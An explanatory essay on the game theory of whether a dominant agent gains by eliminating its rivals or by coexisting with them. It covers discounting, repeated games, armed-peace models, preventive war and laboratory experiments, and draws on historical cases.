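# Should a dominant agent eliminate its rivals? Long horizons, several objectives and satisficing

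## What the question asks and how to frame it

States, rulers, firms and animals all face rivals, and sometimes one party is much stronger than those around it. It can try to eliminate its rivals permanently, or it can leave them in place and deter, contain, bargain with or trade with them. People have long considered which course better serves the stronger party's long-run interests. Thucydides, Hobbes and Rousseau all wrote about the fear that drives one party to attack another. Since the mid-twentieth century, economists and political scientists have also studied the problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

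### Elimination and coexistence

An agent is dominant if it would probably win a fight against any single rival, though not always against all of them together. A rival is any agent that can, now or later, block, tax or threaten what the dominant agent wants. A small firm with a promising patent can be a rival before it has sold anything.

Elimination means permanently ending a rival's capacity to oppose. An agent can do this by destroying the rival, expelling it, or absorbing it, as when a company buys a competitor and dissolves it into its own business. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, model a stark version in which the loser of a conflict can never again raise the resources to challenge the winner, who gets the whole prize from then on.

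Coexistence covers every arrangement that leaves the rival able to act. Under deterrence, the rival keeps all its strength, but a threat means it would lose more than it gained by using it. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, the game theorist Aumann (2005) credited nuclear-armed bombers that flew around the clock with keeping the Cold War from becoming open war. Containment limits where a rival can go or how fast it can grow, and otherwise leaves it alone. Subjugation comes closest to elimination, since a conquered province may obey every order. But if its people could still revolt, the conqueror has to keep a garrison there, and the province remains a rival.

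Payment is the other doubtful case. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of game-theoretic work on conflict, recounts how Carthage avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents, and how the English king Ethelred paid off Danish invaders but, in Kipling's telling, never got rid of them. Such payments restrain a rival for a while and may even make it stronger. Buying a rival out counts as elimination only if the seller cannot come back. If a firm buys a competitor's factories and the founders open a new one the next year, the purchase has only delayed the competition.

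### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a dominant agent should eliminate its rivals involves three questions: whether elimination benefits the dominant agent, whether rational agents will therefore attempt it, and whether it is morally permitted. Answering any one of these does not settle the other two.

Eliminating a rival benefits the dominant agent if its prospects are better with the rival gone than with the rival still there, after accounting for the losses involved in removing it. Whether rational agents will attempt elimination also depends on the rival's choices, so they can forgo an elimination that would benefit the dominant agent or attempt one that would not.

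Even when a dominant agent would gain by eliminating its rival, it may gain more by demanding a share of the prize in return for leaving the rival alone. Baliga and Sjöström treat war as a lottery in which the winner takes everything and both sides suffer losses from the fighting. If the sides can divide the prize and neither likes gambling for its own sake, some division leaves both better off than a war would, such as one that gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning. If the dominant agent fights anyway, something must have prevented the deal, such as a disagreement about who is stronger or a promise that neither side could trust.

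Agents may also fight when neither of them gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* reconstructs the reasoning from Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Two neighbours agree to help build each other's houses. Once the first house is up, its owner is tempted to break the promise, but then has to fear that the cheated neighbour will come and take the house. Killing the neighbour at the first opportunity takes less effort than guarding against this. The neighbour can foresee this and has reason to strike sooner. A small doubt about the other is enough to lead them to fight, even if neither is wicked.

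Baliga and Sjöström analyze a version in which each side knows how averse it is to attacking, but not how averse the other side is. A few players would attack whatever the other side did. Players slightly more averse to attacking do so for fear of meeting one of those few, players more averse still attack for fear of the second group, and so on until everybody attacks. War is then certain, even if the first group is extremely small. The result needs special conditions: an advantage for whoever strikes first, enough uncertainty about the other side, and nobody who would stay peaceful whatever the other side did.

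Game theory can help with the first two questions, but the third, the moral one, belongs to ethics. Aumann calls behaviour rational if it is in a person's best interests given the information that person has, and concludes that war can be rational. He argued that people who dismiss war as irrational will not find the incentives that would prevent it, and did not mean to defend war. Moral scruples can still enter the calculation, because an agent's payoffs are supposed to reflect everything it cares about, so hatred of bloodshed lowers its payoff from eliminating a rival. Unselfish agents can also come into conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines two saints, one devoted to the starving children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogotá, who compete for help from the same aid agency and end up with an outcome that is worse for both causes.

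### Expected value, discounting and equilibrium

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A maximising agent picks the option with the highest expected value, while a satisficing agent accepts any option that meets a set standard. Expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of rational choice, recommends maximising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes theories of this kind as a minimal account of rationality, because they concern how an agent's attitudes fit together and set aside whether its desires are appropriate.

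When results arrive over time, the agent also has to weigh later results against earlier ones. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next period relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a payment of 100 is worth 90 today if it arrives next period and 81 if it arrives the period after. A payment of x in every period forever, starting now, is worth x/(1 − δ), which is 10x at δ = 0.9 and 25x at δ = 0.96.

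A low δ can reflect a low chance that the game will continue, as well as impatience. In a laboratory experiment, McBride and Skaperdas represented the discount factor by a fixed probability that the game would go on. By the same logic, even a ruler who cares about posterity has a low δ if they may well lose the throne next year.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) gives an example in which two players each choose war or peace. Each gets 4 if both choose peace and 2 if both choose war. If only one chooses war, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Mutual peace is an equilibrium because a player that switched to war would get 3 instead of 4. Mutual war is also an equilibrium because a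 player that switched to peace would get 0 instead of 2. Which one occurs depends on what each player expects the other to do. Thomas Schelling, the economist who founded much of the modern theory of deterrence, thought that rational, fully informed players would settle on peace, but that a little nervousness could undo it.

Many equilibria depend on threats, and a threat is credible only if carrying it out would be worthwhile when the time came. An agent can make its threat credible by cutting off its own retreat, as a general does by burning the bridges behind the army. Game theorists test credibility with a stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to be the best available from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if all goes well. For deterrence to work, the means of retaliation must also physically survive the first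 strike, a requirement the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences draws from Schelling. A dominant agent that could destroy those means in one strike would have little to fear from the threat.

Repetition makes threats much more powerful. In an example from Aumann, Rowena can divide a sum evenly, so that she and Colin get 10 each, or greedily, so that she gets 100 and he gets 1. At the same moment, Colin can cancel the division, which leaves both with nothing. If they play only once, Rowena takes her 100 and Colin lets her, since 1 is better than nothing. If they play every year, Colin can threaten to cancel every later division after a single greedy one. Rowena would then gain 90 once by being greedy but lose 10 in every later year. If her discount factor is δ, those later losses are worth 10δ/(1 − δ) today, which is exactly 90 at δ = 0.9. If she is more patient, with δ above 0.9, she does better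 to divide evenly.

Colin's threat is not yet credible, because punishing for ever hurts him as well. Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, showed how to make such a threat credible when players do not discount the future. Players punish only long enough to make the offence unprofitable, and anyone who fails to punish is punished in turn. Results of this kind are called folk theorems. Roughly, if players are patient enough, any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold that player down to can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. The influence of expected later periods on present choices is called the shadow of the future.

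The example, in which Rowena is much the stronger party, works as an argument for coexistence only because Colin will still be there next year. As McBride and Skaperdas point out, an eliminated rival cannot punish anyone. In their model of armed peace, where each side must keep devoting resources to defending a settlement, greater patience makes conflict more likely.

### A worked example

Suppose a dominant agent gets 60 in every period if it coexists with its one rival. If it tries to eliminate the rival, it immediately loses 150. The attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.8, where q is the probability of winning a conflict. The agent then gets 80 in every period, starting with the present one. If the attempt fails, the agent gets 20 in every period instead.

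Coexistence is worth 60/(1 − δ). The attempt yields 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 a period on average, so it is worth 68/(1 − δ) − 150.

| Discount factor δ | Coexistence | Elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 600 | 530 |
| about 0.947 | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| 0.96 | 1,500 | 1,550 |

The rows differ only in the agent's patience. The attempt brings in 8 more per period on average, so recovering the 150 takes 18.75 periods. An agent with δ = 0.9 counts the whole future as only ten periods, which is too few. At δ = 0.96 the future counts as 25 periods, so the attempt is worthwhile.

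Patience helps here only because the average gain per period is positive. If q fell to 0.7, the gain would shrink from 8 to 2 and the break-even δ would rise to about 0.987. At q = 2/3 the gain is zero. Below that, elimination isn't worthwhile however patient the agent is, and a more patient agent would lose more by trying.

The averages also leave out a large risk. At δ = 0.96 the attempt is worth 1,850 if it succeeds and 350 if it fails, against a certain 1,500 from coexistence. A maximising agent accepts a one-in-five chance of disaster for an expected gain of 50. If both sides could count on the payments continuing, the rival could easily dissuade the agent by paying it slightly more than 2 a period, which would raise the value of coexistence above 1,550. A rival facing destruction would presumably offer far more.

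The calculation rests on several simplifying assumptions. There is only one rival, so nobody else joins the fight, is alarmed by the result or takes the rival's place. The gains from success last forever. The agent has one objective, measured by a single number. The rival is worth the same in every period, so it never becomes a greater danger or a more useful partner. Formal work on war often starts from similar simplifications. Baliga and Sjöström assume two unified actors, a perfectly divisible prize and a war that ends the game, and they note that other researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions. Relaxing such assumptions can move the break-even point a long way in either direction.

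### The strong claim and its denial

One sweeping answer is that a far-sighted agent with many aims should eliminate all its rivals, while an agent satisfied with a single modest goal need not. This claim has some intuitive force. A far-sighted agent considers the harm a rival might do in every later period, and the more things it wants, the more ways a rival could obstruct it. An agent that wants one small thing can perhaps get it with its rivals still around.

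Those who deny the claim can accept that elimination sometimes pays, as in the example at δ = 0.96. They reject the inference from patience and many aims to eliminating everyone else. Rowena divides evenly *because* she is far-sighted. An agent with many aims may find that some of them depend on something only a living rival can supply. An agent with a modest goal could also attack. If it wants only to keep what it already has, with as near to certainty as possible, one dangerous neighbour could be reason enough to strike.

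## Why patience can favour elimination

### Cooperation needs a rival that survives

As Rowena and Colin showed, patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the prisoner's dilemma to make this idea famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Each player in this game earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the game repeats, two strategies can make cooperation worthwhile. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A Grim player cooperates until somebody defects, and defects from then on.

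Dal Bó tested the prediction on 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005). They played in pairs, and in half of the sessions a die roll after each round decided whether the pair continued. In one version of the game, each player earned 65 points a round if both cooperated and 35 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 100 and left the other with 10. A player who defects against a Grim player therefore gains 35 points once and loses 30 in every later round, so cooperation can hold only if the chance of another round is at least about 0.54. In the other version, mutual cooperation earned each player 75 and mutual defection 45, which lowers the break-even chance to about 0.45. When the chance of another round was 0.5, both players cooperated in 19% of cases in the second version and 3% in the first.

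Across both versions, the students cooperated 9% of the time in one-round games, 27% when the continuation probability was 0.5 and 38% when it was 0.75. Longer games alone cannot explain the increase. Other students played games they knew would last exactly four rounds, the expected length at 0.75. Only 11% of them cooperated in the fourth round, compared with 35% in the fourth round of the open-ended games.

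In all these games, the victim of a defection was still there in the next round and could defect in turn. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2017) drops this assumption in a model of competing firms. A firm that earns too little for too long may go bankrupt and leave the market for good. Any firm can start a price war and keep its prices very low until either it or its rivals run out of money. If the firms are patient enough and no newcomers can enter, then under fairly broad conditions every Nash equilibrium involves an almost immediate price war, which lasts until at most one firm remains. Patience makes many cooperative outcomes possible when rivals cannot disappear, but under these conditions it rules them out.

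The losses of a price war matter little to a patient firm, because the monopoly that follows lasts much longer than the war and a bankrupt rival cannot retaliate. The firms' finances also fluctuate in this model, so whichever firm is stronger today has a reason to start a price war before it loses its lead. Wiseman gives the example of the steamboat trade between New Jersey and Manhattan in 1824–1826, when Cornelius Vanderbilt's Union Line at one point charged nothing and gave its passengers a free dinner. The rival Exchange Line, which had far less money, collapsed.

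American railways in the 1880s, by contrast, could not count on a price war to eliminate a rival. Courts relieved bankrupt lines of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to win business, so a price war could ruin a railway's owners and still leave the railway running as a cheaper competitor than before. Wiseman notes that if firms cannot drive each other out, the usual arguments for collusion apply again.

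### The cost of an armed peace

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argued that two rational states or factions may go to war even if neither misjudges the other. Both would gain in the short run by settling. But the side that wins today is better placed to win later, so the rewards of winning compound, and a side that settles gives up its chance of a permanent advantage. The more the two sides value the future, the more that chance is worth to them and the more likely war becomes.

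McBride and Skaperdas derived an exact threshold from this argument. Two agents, A and B, contest a prize worth Y in every period. To maintain their claims, A must spend eA on arms each period and B must spend eB. If they settle, they divide Y and face the same situation in the next period. If they fight, only φY survives in that period, and A wins with probability qA and B with probability qB, where qA + qB = 1. The winner then receives all of Y in every later period and no longer needs arms, while the loser gets nothing.

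If there were only one period, nobody would fight, because a bargain would leave both sides better off.

With later periods the comparison changes. Suppose both sides have already paid for this period's arms. The later periods together carry a weight of δ/(1 − δ), which is 1 at δ = 0.5, 3 at δ = 0.75 and 9 at δ = 0.9. For A, fighting is then worth

qA × [φY + δY/(1 − δ)]

and for B it is worth the same expression with qB in place of qA. To keep B from fighting, A has to let it have a payment S in every period that is worth at least as much to B, after B has paid for its own arms in later periods. The smallest payment that achieves this is

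S = qB × [φ(1 − δ) + δ] × Y + δeB.

The first part of the payment rises with B's chance of winning, and the second covers the cost of B's future arms. A dominant agent that buys peace this way therefore bears the cost of both arsenals, its own directly and its rival's through the payment.

Whether A is willing to pay depends on what would be left. The quickest way to find out is to add up what the two sides get together. If they fight, the total is φY + δY/(1 − δ), since one of them is sure to win. If they settle, it is Y + δ(Y − eA − eB)/(1 − δ). Settling yields at least as much as fighting when

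(1 − φ)Y ≥ δ(eA + eB)/(1 − δ).

The left side is the damage from one period of fighting, and the right side is the present value of all the arms that peace would require from the next period on. Solving for δ, the two sides fight when

δ > Y(1 − φ) / [eA + eB + Y(1 − φ)].

Above this threshold no division of the prize can satisfy both sides, because an armed peace leaves less to divide than a war does. The earlier argument that some bargain always beats fighting depended on peace using up no resources. Even if one side could borrow against its future income to pay off the other, the total would still be too small.

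Both sides would do better to disarm and share the prize than to fight or keep an armed peace. But nobody can enforce such an agreement, and whichever side kept its weapons could take everything. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that courts or other third parties could enforce disarmament, and that people who value the future highly have more reason to invest in building such institutions. In this model, patience favours war only as long as those institutions are missing.

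### Strength sets the terms

The probabilities of winning appear in the payment S but cancel out of the threshold, because B loses whatever A gains from a better chance of victory.

Take Y = 100, φ = 0.7 and arms costing 30 a period on each side, so that the threshold is 30/90, or one third. Let δ be 0.25, which is low enough for peace. If the two sides are equally likely to win, A has to give B about 46 in every period. If an advantage such as better terrain cuts B's chance of winning to one in five, 23 is enough. Both pairs settle at this δ, but at δ = 0.75 both go to war, and the stronger A's advantage only improves its odds of winning.

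A stronger party can therefore demand a larger share, but in this model strength alone gives it no reason to prefer elimination. Whether it prefers elimination depends on how much the two sides have to spend to keep the peace.

That spending could be very small if the dominant agent is secure. If A needs just 2 a period to be safe while B still spends 30, the threshold rises only from 0.33 to 0.48, because A still has to compensate B for its arms. If B also spends just 2, the threshold is 0.88, and if neither side needs arms, no agent with δ below 1 would fight. An agent that could crush its rival at any time, and that the rival cannot seriously threaten, may therefore have the least to gain from doing so, because it already gets most of the prize and spends little guarding it.

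Even if the arms bill is small, elimination becomes worthwhile at some level of patience, as long as the bill is above zero and the damage from fighting lasts only one period.

McBride and Skaperdas also found that patience encourages war more when the two sides choose their own arms. The prize in a fight is the whole discounted future, so patient opponents arm more heavily. In the version where arms affect the odds most strongly, each side spends a quarter of [φ + δ/(1 − δ)]Y. With Y = 100 and φ = 0.7, each spends 30 at δ = 1/3 and 92.5 at δ = 0.75. At δ = 0.75, the two sides would together spend 185 a period to share 100, so no armed peace could last. But in this version arms cost both sides the same and are equally effective, so the two sides arm equally and each wins half the time. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a secure dominant agent would spend.

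Peace is not assured even below the threshold. In *Trade openness and the settlement of domestic disputes*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015) examined a similar contest between two groups over a country's land and found that open conflict is always an equilibrium, even when both groups would be better off settling. Either side can start a war alone, so a group that expects an attack gains nothing by offering peace. A settlement also holds only if neither side would gain by arming a little more than the other expects and then attacking, which is a stricter condition than both sides being better off settling.

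Garfinkel and Syropoulos's result depends mainly on the assumption that the victor holds the land for ever without any more arms, which they call "not innocuous". If the loser could fight again, the winner might have to spend more on arms than under a settlement, and war would no longer be attractive. They defend the assumption by supposing that defeat cripples the loser's organisation and perhaps its will to fight. McBride and Skaperdas had earlier used a somewhat weaker assumption, that a side drops out only after losing a series of small conflicts, and patience still favoured war. Neither version allows for new rivals, who could force the victor to arm again.

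### Testing the threshold in the laboratory

McBride and Skaperdas tested their threshold on 72 students in the laboratory Dal Bó had used, with the same three continuation probabilities. The prize was 100 points a round, arms cost each player 30, and a conflict destroyed 30 points of the prize in the first round. The instructions called settlement "split" and conflict "flip" to avoid suggestive language. If both players chose split, each received 20 points a round. If either chose flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing afterwards.

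In a one-round game, splitting was worth 20 points and flipping was worth 5 on average. With a continuation probability of 0.5, splitting was worth 40 and flipping 55. With 0.75, they were worth 80 and 155. Players were predicted to switch from settlement to conflict at a continuation probability of one third.

The students chose conflict 27% of the time when the game could not continue, 63% of the time at 0.5 and 66% at 0.75. Set beside Dal Bó's results, the same change in the shadow of the future moved behaviour in opposite directions:

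| Continuation probability | Cooperation when the other player survives | Choice of settlement when a conflict removes the loser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 37% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 34% |

Because one player could impose a conflict on both, peace was rarer than these choices suggest. Pairs settled 51% of the time at a continuation probability of 0, 13% at 0.5 and 8% at 0.75.

The results support the direction of the prediction better than its details. As the continuation probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the average gain from conflict grew from 15 points to 75, but the overall share of students choosing conflict hardly changed. In the session where the probability rose step by step, that share increased at each step, from 22% to 51% to 73%. In the other two sessions, it levelled off above 0.5. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that differences in attitudes to risk, or the order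 of the games, may explain this.

Students who understood the incentive were also more likely to respond to it as predicted. Of the 72 students, 39 followed the predicted pattern, choosing conflict more often at both of the higher probabilities of continuing than at 0. Afterwards, 52 students said that a higher chance of continuing had made them more likely to choose conflict, and could explain why. Two thirds of them had followed the predicted pattern, compared with only a fifth of the other students.

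The experiment shows that many people will gamble on eliminating a rival if they know that one victory is final. The students knew this from the rules, but no ruler or company has that knowledge. Each student also made only one choice per match, so a pair that settled had no later chance to attack, and nobody could learn from how the other side behaved. The two players always had equal odds, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when one is clearly stronger. The model predicts that an advantage makes no difference to the choice between war and peace. But a player with an 80% chance of winning faces much less risk than one with a 50% chance, and people who dislike risk might respond to that.

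### Deterring a threat or removing it

President Eisenhower considered much the same trade-off in a 1953 letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. The United States could deter the Soviet Union by staying ready to inflict greater losses than it would suffer. But Eisenhower feared that if it had to do so indefinitely, the expense would lead either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". In that case, Americans would have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best available moment.

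*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses the letter to illustrate a general choice between spending part of a state's resources on deterrence in every period and attacking once. If the state attacks and wins, it can consume what it would otherwise have spent on its military. Eisenhower seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but he worried that it would cost too much for too long. The Soviet Union's growing nuclear force gave the United States a separate reason to act early, so the letter does not show the effect of this cost alone. In any case, the United States chose to keep paying for deterrence.

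Powell's formal version differs from the model of McBride and Skaperdas in one important respect: the damage from war is permanent. If the two states' combined resources are 1 and both are extremely patient, at least one of them prefers war when

1 − φ < eA + eB + φg.

Here φ is the share of resources that survives in every later period. The term g measures the advantage of taking the initiative. It equals A's chance of winning when A rearms for war and attacks, minus A's chance of winning when B does so. If g is zero, the condition compares the yearly loss from a damaged world with the yearly cost of deterrence.

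Suppose deterrence uses 8% of combined resources. If attacking first gives no advantage, at least one side prefers war when it would permanently destroy less than 8%. If war would destroy 30%, g must exceed about 0.31, so attacking first would have to shift the probability of winning by more than about 31 percentage points. The condition does not show that the dominant state is the one that wants to fight.

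Patience also does less to favour war when the damage is permanent. In the model of McBride and Skaperdas, the condition for war becomes δ(eA + eB) > (1 − φ)Y. If the two sides spend less on arms each period than they would lose to the lasting damage, war is never worthwhile, however patient they are. McBride and Skaperdas put average military spending in 2007 at around 2.5% of national income. Suppose two rivals together spend that share of the income they are contesting. A war that destroyed 30% of a single year's income would be worthwhile at any δ above about 0.92, but a war that left income 3% lower for ever would not be worthwhile at any δ. The strength of the case for elimination therefore depends heavily on whether the victor's territory, market or workforce recovers.

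How much a country spends on arms also depends on what it expects its rival to do. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models two countries that choose their arms at the same time, see each other's choice and then decide whether to attack. If war is cheap enough, evenly matched countries attack each other to avoid paying for arms in the future. If war is expensive enough, they can live in peace without arms.

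In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries have equal incomes, δ is 0.5, a winner gains half of the loser's income and the loser keeps nothing. When both expect war, each spends 37.5% of its income on arms, and they fight if war costs each less than an eighth of a year's income. If war would cost each more than half a year's income, unarmed peace is possible. Jackson and Morelli stress that the certainty of war depends on a kind of coordination, in which each country arms heavily because it expects the other to. The future arms costs that make an attack attractive come partly from that expectation, so changing it could remove much of the reason to attack.

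Between the two extremes, war breaks out with some probability in each period, and countries arm at different levels. Some choose a low level that invites attack, some a high level in order to attack, and others a middle level that is enough to deter strong countries but not enough to make attacking weak ones worthwhile. In a simplified version with only these three levels, greater patience makes war less likely in any given period, provided that the cost of war is low enough. As patience increases, fewer countries choose the low or high level and more choose the middle one. Patience therefore does not always make war more likely, even when the winner takes over the loser for good.

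### When better weapons destroy more

McBride and Skaperdas treat the destruction from war as fixed, so heavy arms make peace expensive without making war more destructive. Smith, Houser and colleagues object in *The Costs of Conflict* (2014) that this makes a fight with fists as destructive as one with tanks and missiles. In their model, each unit of arms destroys an additional part of the prize if war breaks out. More arms therefore make peace more expensive and war more destructive. These two effects cancel, so the amount of arms no longer affects whether the two sides fight.

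They tested both models on 108 students at George Mason University. The prize was again 100 a round, and the continuation probability was 0.75. Each player could buy up to five units of arms at 10 apiece. These arms determined the player's share under a settlement or chance of winning a conflict. The students chose conflict 37.5% of the time when each unit of arms permanently destroyed 10 points of the prize in a conflict, and 72.4% of the time when a conflict destroyed 10 points however many arms the players had bought.

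The two conditions differ both in how destruction is linked to arms and in how much a conflict destroys. In the first condition the students bought about three units each, so a conflict would typically have destroyed around 60 of the 100 points, six times as much as in the second. The results show that people fight less when fighting ruins more of the prize, but not how much of the effect comes from each difference.

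Smith and colleagues also raised the price of arms to 30 a unit. Where destruction depended on arms, conflict rose from 37.5% to 55%. Their model predicted this rise because more expensive arms make an armed peace more expensive to maintain. Where destruction was fixed, conflict stayed about the same, at 69%. But the rules rounded any losses in a match up to zero, and losses were common at the higher price. They accept that this may have encouraged some students to gamble.

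Whether a dominant agent should eliminate a rival therefore depends largely on the source of its superiority. If it can win only with weapons that wreck the territory it wants, its strength makes elimination more likely to succeed but also more destructive. An agent that can remove a rival with little damage, for example by buying a controlling stake in a company, has less reason to refrain.

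## Rising rivals and promises that cannot be kept

The models in the last section hold each side's chance of winning constant. A dominant agent that expects its rival to catch up has another reason to attack, and it would have this reason even if peace required no arms.

### The preventive motive

In a preventive war, a state attacks a rising rival before the rival becomes stronger. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, attributed such wars to a commitment problem. The rising side would like to promise to keep the current terms, since a war now would probably go badly for it. But once it is stronger it can demand better terms, and nobody can hold it to its promise.

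Suppose a leader and a rising rival have to divide a prize of 100 in each of two periods. The leader's chance of winning a war, q, is 0.8 in the first period but 0.3 in the second. The winner takes everything from then on, and a war costs the leader 20. Both sides value the two periods equally. In each period the rival proposes a division, which the leader can accept or answer with war.

War in the first period is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 to the leader. If the leader waits, war in the second period will be worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10, so the rival will then offer it only 10. Even if the rival gives up the whole of the first prize, peace is worth only 100 + 10 = 110, and the leader attacks. If q were going to fall only to 0.7, the rival would have to offer 50 in the second period. Peace could then be worth 150, and the leader would prefer it. The leader would break even if q fell to 0.6.

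If the war also takes 20 from the rival, the rival can expect only 20 from fighting. Both would do better under a peace that gave the leader 75 and the rival 25 in each period. But in the second period the rival could cut the leader's share to 10, and the leader would have to accept.

Nobody would fight in the second period of this example, because the leader would accept its 10. Fearon argues that a declining state can have reason to attack even if it never expects to be attacked, because it fears the peace it would have to accept from a stronger rival. A rising rival therefore can't calm the leader just by proving that it has no plans for war. In a pre-emptive war, by contrast, a state strikes an enemy that it believes is about to attack.

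A more patient leader has a stronger motive to attack. If the leader gives the second period a weight of δ, war now is worth 60 + 80δ and peace at most 100 + 10δ, so it attacks only if δ is above about 0.57. A less patient leader takes the first period's prize and accepts the later decline.

The leader has less reason to attack if it is unsure that it will decline. Suppose q may stay at 0.8, and that the rival would then have to offer 60 in the second period. The leader attacks only if it thinks q is more than 40% likely to fall to 0.3. Bismarck came to distrust forecasts of this kind, and compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death.

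### How large and how sudden the shift must be

Powell derived a general condition for bargaining to fail in this way. Let MR(t) be what the rising rival could expect to secure from period t on by fighting in that period, and let MD(t) be the same for the dominant agent. Let T be the total value the two have to divide from now on, which is Y/(1 − δ) if the prize arrives in every period for ever.

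The rival can offer the dominant agent all of the present prize. It can also promise part of the later ones, but nobody will believe a promise that leaves the rival with less than it could then take by force. The most it can credibly offer is therefore T − δMR(t+1). If the dominant agent can get more than this by fighting now, no offer will satisfy it. Rearranged, the condition for war is

δMR(t+1) − MR(t) > T − [MR(t) + MD(t)].

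The left side is the rival's gain in strength over one period, and the right side is what the two sides together would save by not fighting. War follows when the gain is larger than the saving.

If both sides are very patient and a war leaves a share φ of the prize in every later period, the condition becomes φΔ > 1 − φ, where Δ is the fall in the dominant agent's chance of winning.

| Share of the prize that war permanently destroys | Fall in q needed to cause war |
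|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | more than 11 |
| 20% | more than 25 |
| 30% | more than 43 |
| 50% or more | no fall is large enough |

The condition does not depend on the level of q, so a dominant agent may attack even if its rival is not going to overtake it. If the agent's chance of winning will drop from 0.95 to 0.65, it will still be the favourite, but the drop is large enough to make it attack if a war would destroy only a fifth of the prize.

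The speed of the drop matters as much as its size. If the same drop of 30 points is spread evenly over six periods, q falls by only 5 points in each, and the condition never holds. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe how the rising side can instead extract a series of small concessions, none of them large enough to be worth a war. A dominant agent can lose its position this way even though attacking was never worthwhile.

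Powell's condition is demanding because it guarantees war however the two sides share the savings from peace. The worked example assumed that the rival would keep all of them. If the leader could claim them all instead, it would get 30 in the second period plus whatever a war would cost the rival. The leader would still attack if that cost were below 10. If the cost were 20, peace could bring the leader 150, and war could be avoided. A leader that expects to remain a good negotiator therefore has less reason to attack than one that expects to accept whatever its rival offers.

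Powell found the same mechanism in situations that look quite different. If whoever strikes first is much more likely to win, a state that holds back gives its rival a sudden gain in power. A concession can have the same effect. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967, where control of the disputed land would have strengthened the holder in the next dispute. The mechanism also appears in models of coups, civil wars, and governments that shield their policies from the next government even though this makes the policies work somewhat less well.

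Better information does not remove the problem. Powell argues that Britain became more willing to fight in the late 1930s as it grew surer of Hitler's aims, because it concluded that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. If war came only from ignorance, it should become less likely as each side learns what the other wants.

### Laboratory tests

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, had 72 students play a version of Fearon's game in anonymous pairs. In each period, one player proposed how to divide a dollar, and the other accepted or rejected the offer. Rejection triggered a lottery for the whole dollar in that period and every later one. The lottery cost each player 20 cents. The proposer's chance of winning it was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 from then on. After each period, the game continued with a probability of 0.7 for half the students and 0.3 for the other half.

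In this game the responder should reject every first offer if

δq2 − q1 > c(1 − δ)²,

where q1 and q2 are the rising player's chances of winning, before and after the shift, and c is the responder's cost of war as a share of one period's prize. With Tingley's numbers, this holds whenever δ is above 0.5. At 0.7 the model predicts that responders reject everything, while at 0.3 they should accept an offer of 73 cents, and proposers should make it.

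The students played the full set of opponents twice. The first time, the group with the higher continuation probability rejected 54% of first offers and the group with the lower probability rejected 55%. The second time, the rates were 63% and 51%, a difference that was only weakly significant. Among offers of at least 70 cents, the rates were 61% and 35%, a clear difference.

Responders therefore moved in the predicted direction once they had some experience, but the model had predicted rejection rates of 100% and 0%. Low offers explain part of the gap. At the lower continuation probability, offers in the second set of games averaged 63 cents, so many responders had good reason to refuse. The generous offers give a better test, although proposers chose who received them, so they were not randomly assigned.

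Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, varied other parts of the problem in a two-stage game. Only the declining player could start a war, so it had no attack to fear, and its only reason to fight was the prospect of a worse deal later. Players fought less often when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could commit in advance to its second offer, but these effects were much smaller than the theory predicts. War also became less common when players could exchange messages beforehand, even though the messages were not binding, or when they met the same partner repeatedly. Some people evidently make and believe promises that should have no effect according to the theory. High fighting costs almost eliminated war, provided the rising player gave up as much as it could in the first stage.

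Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, separated the effects of the commitment problem from those of private information, the other standard explanation for war between rational opponents. The commitment problem made conflict much more frequent. When power was shifting, hiding information from the players made no significant difference. Quek also found that Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War fit the experimental results. Japan was much weaker than the United States, so a state can have the preventive motive without being dominant.

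### Whether fighting ends the problem

A preventive war makes sense only if it stops the rival's rise. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that the theory explains how such wars begin but not how they end. Destroying one side would end the commitment problem, but wars rarely end that way. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without total military victory for either side. If the commitment problem remains after the war, the fighting has achieved nothing. And if two states can make peace while the balance of power is still shifting, the shift cannot be what prevented peace before.

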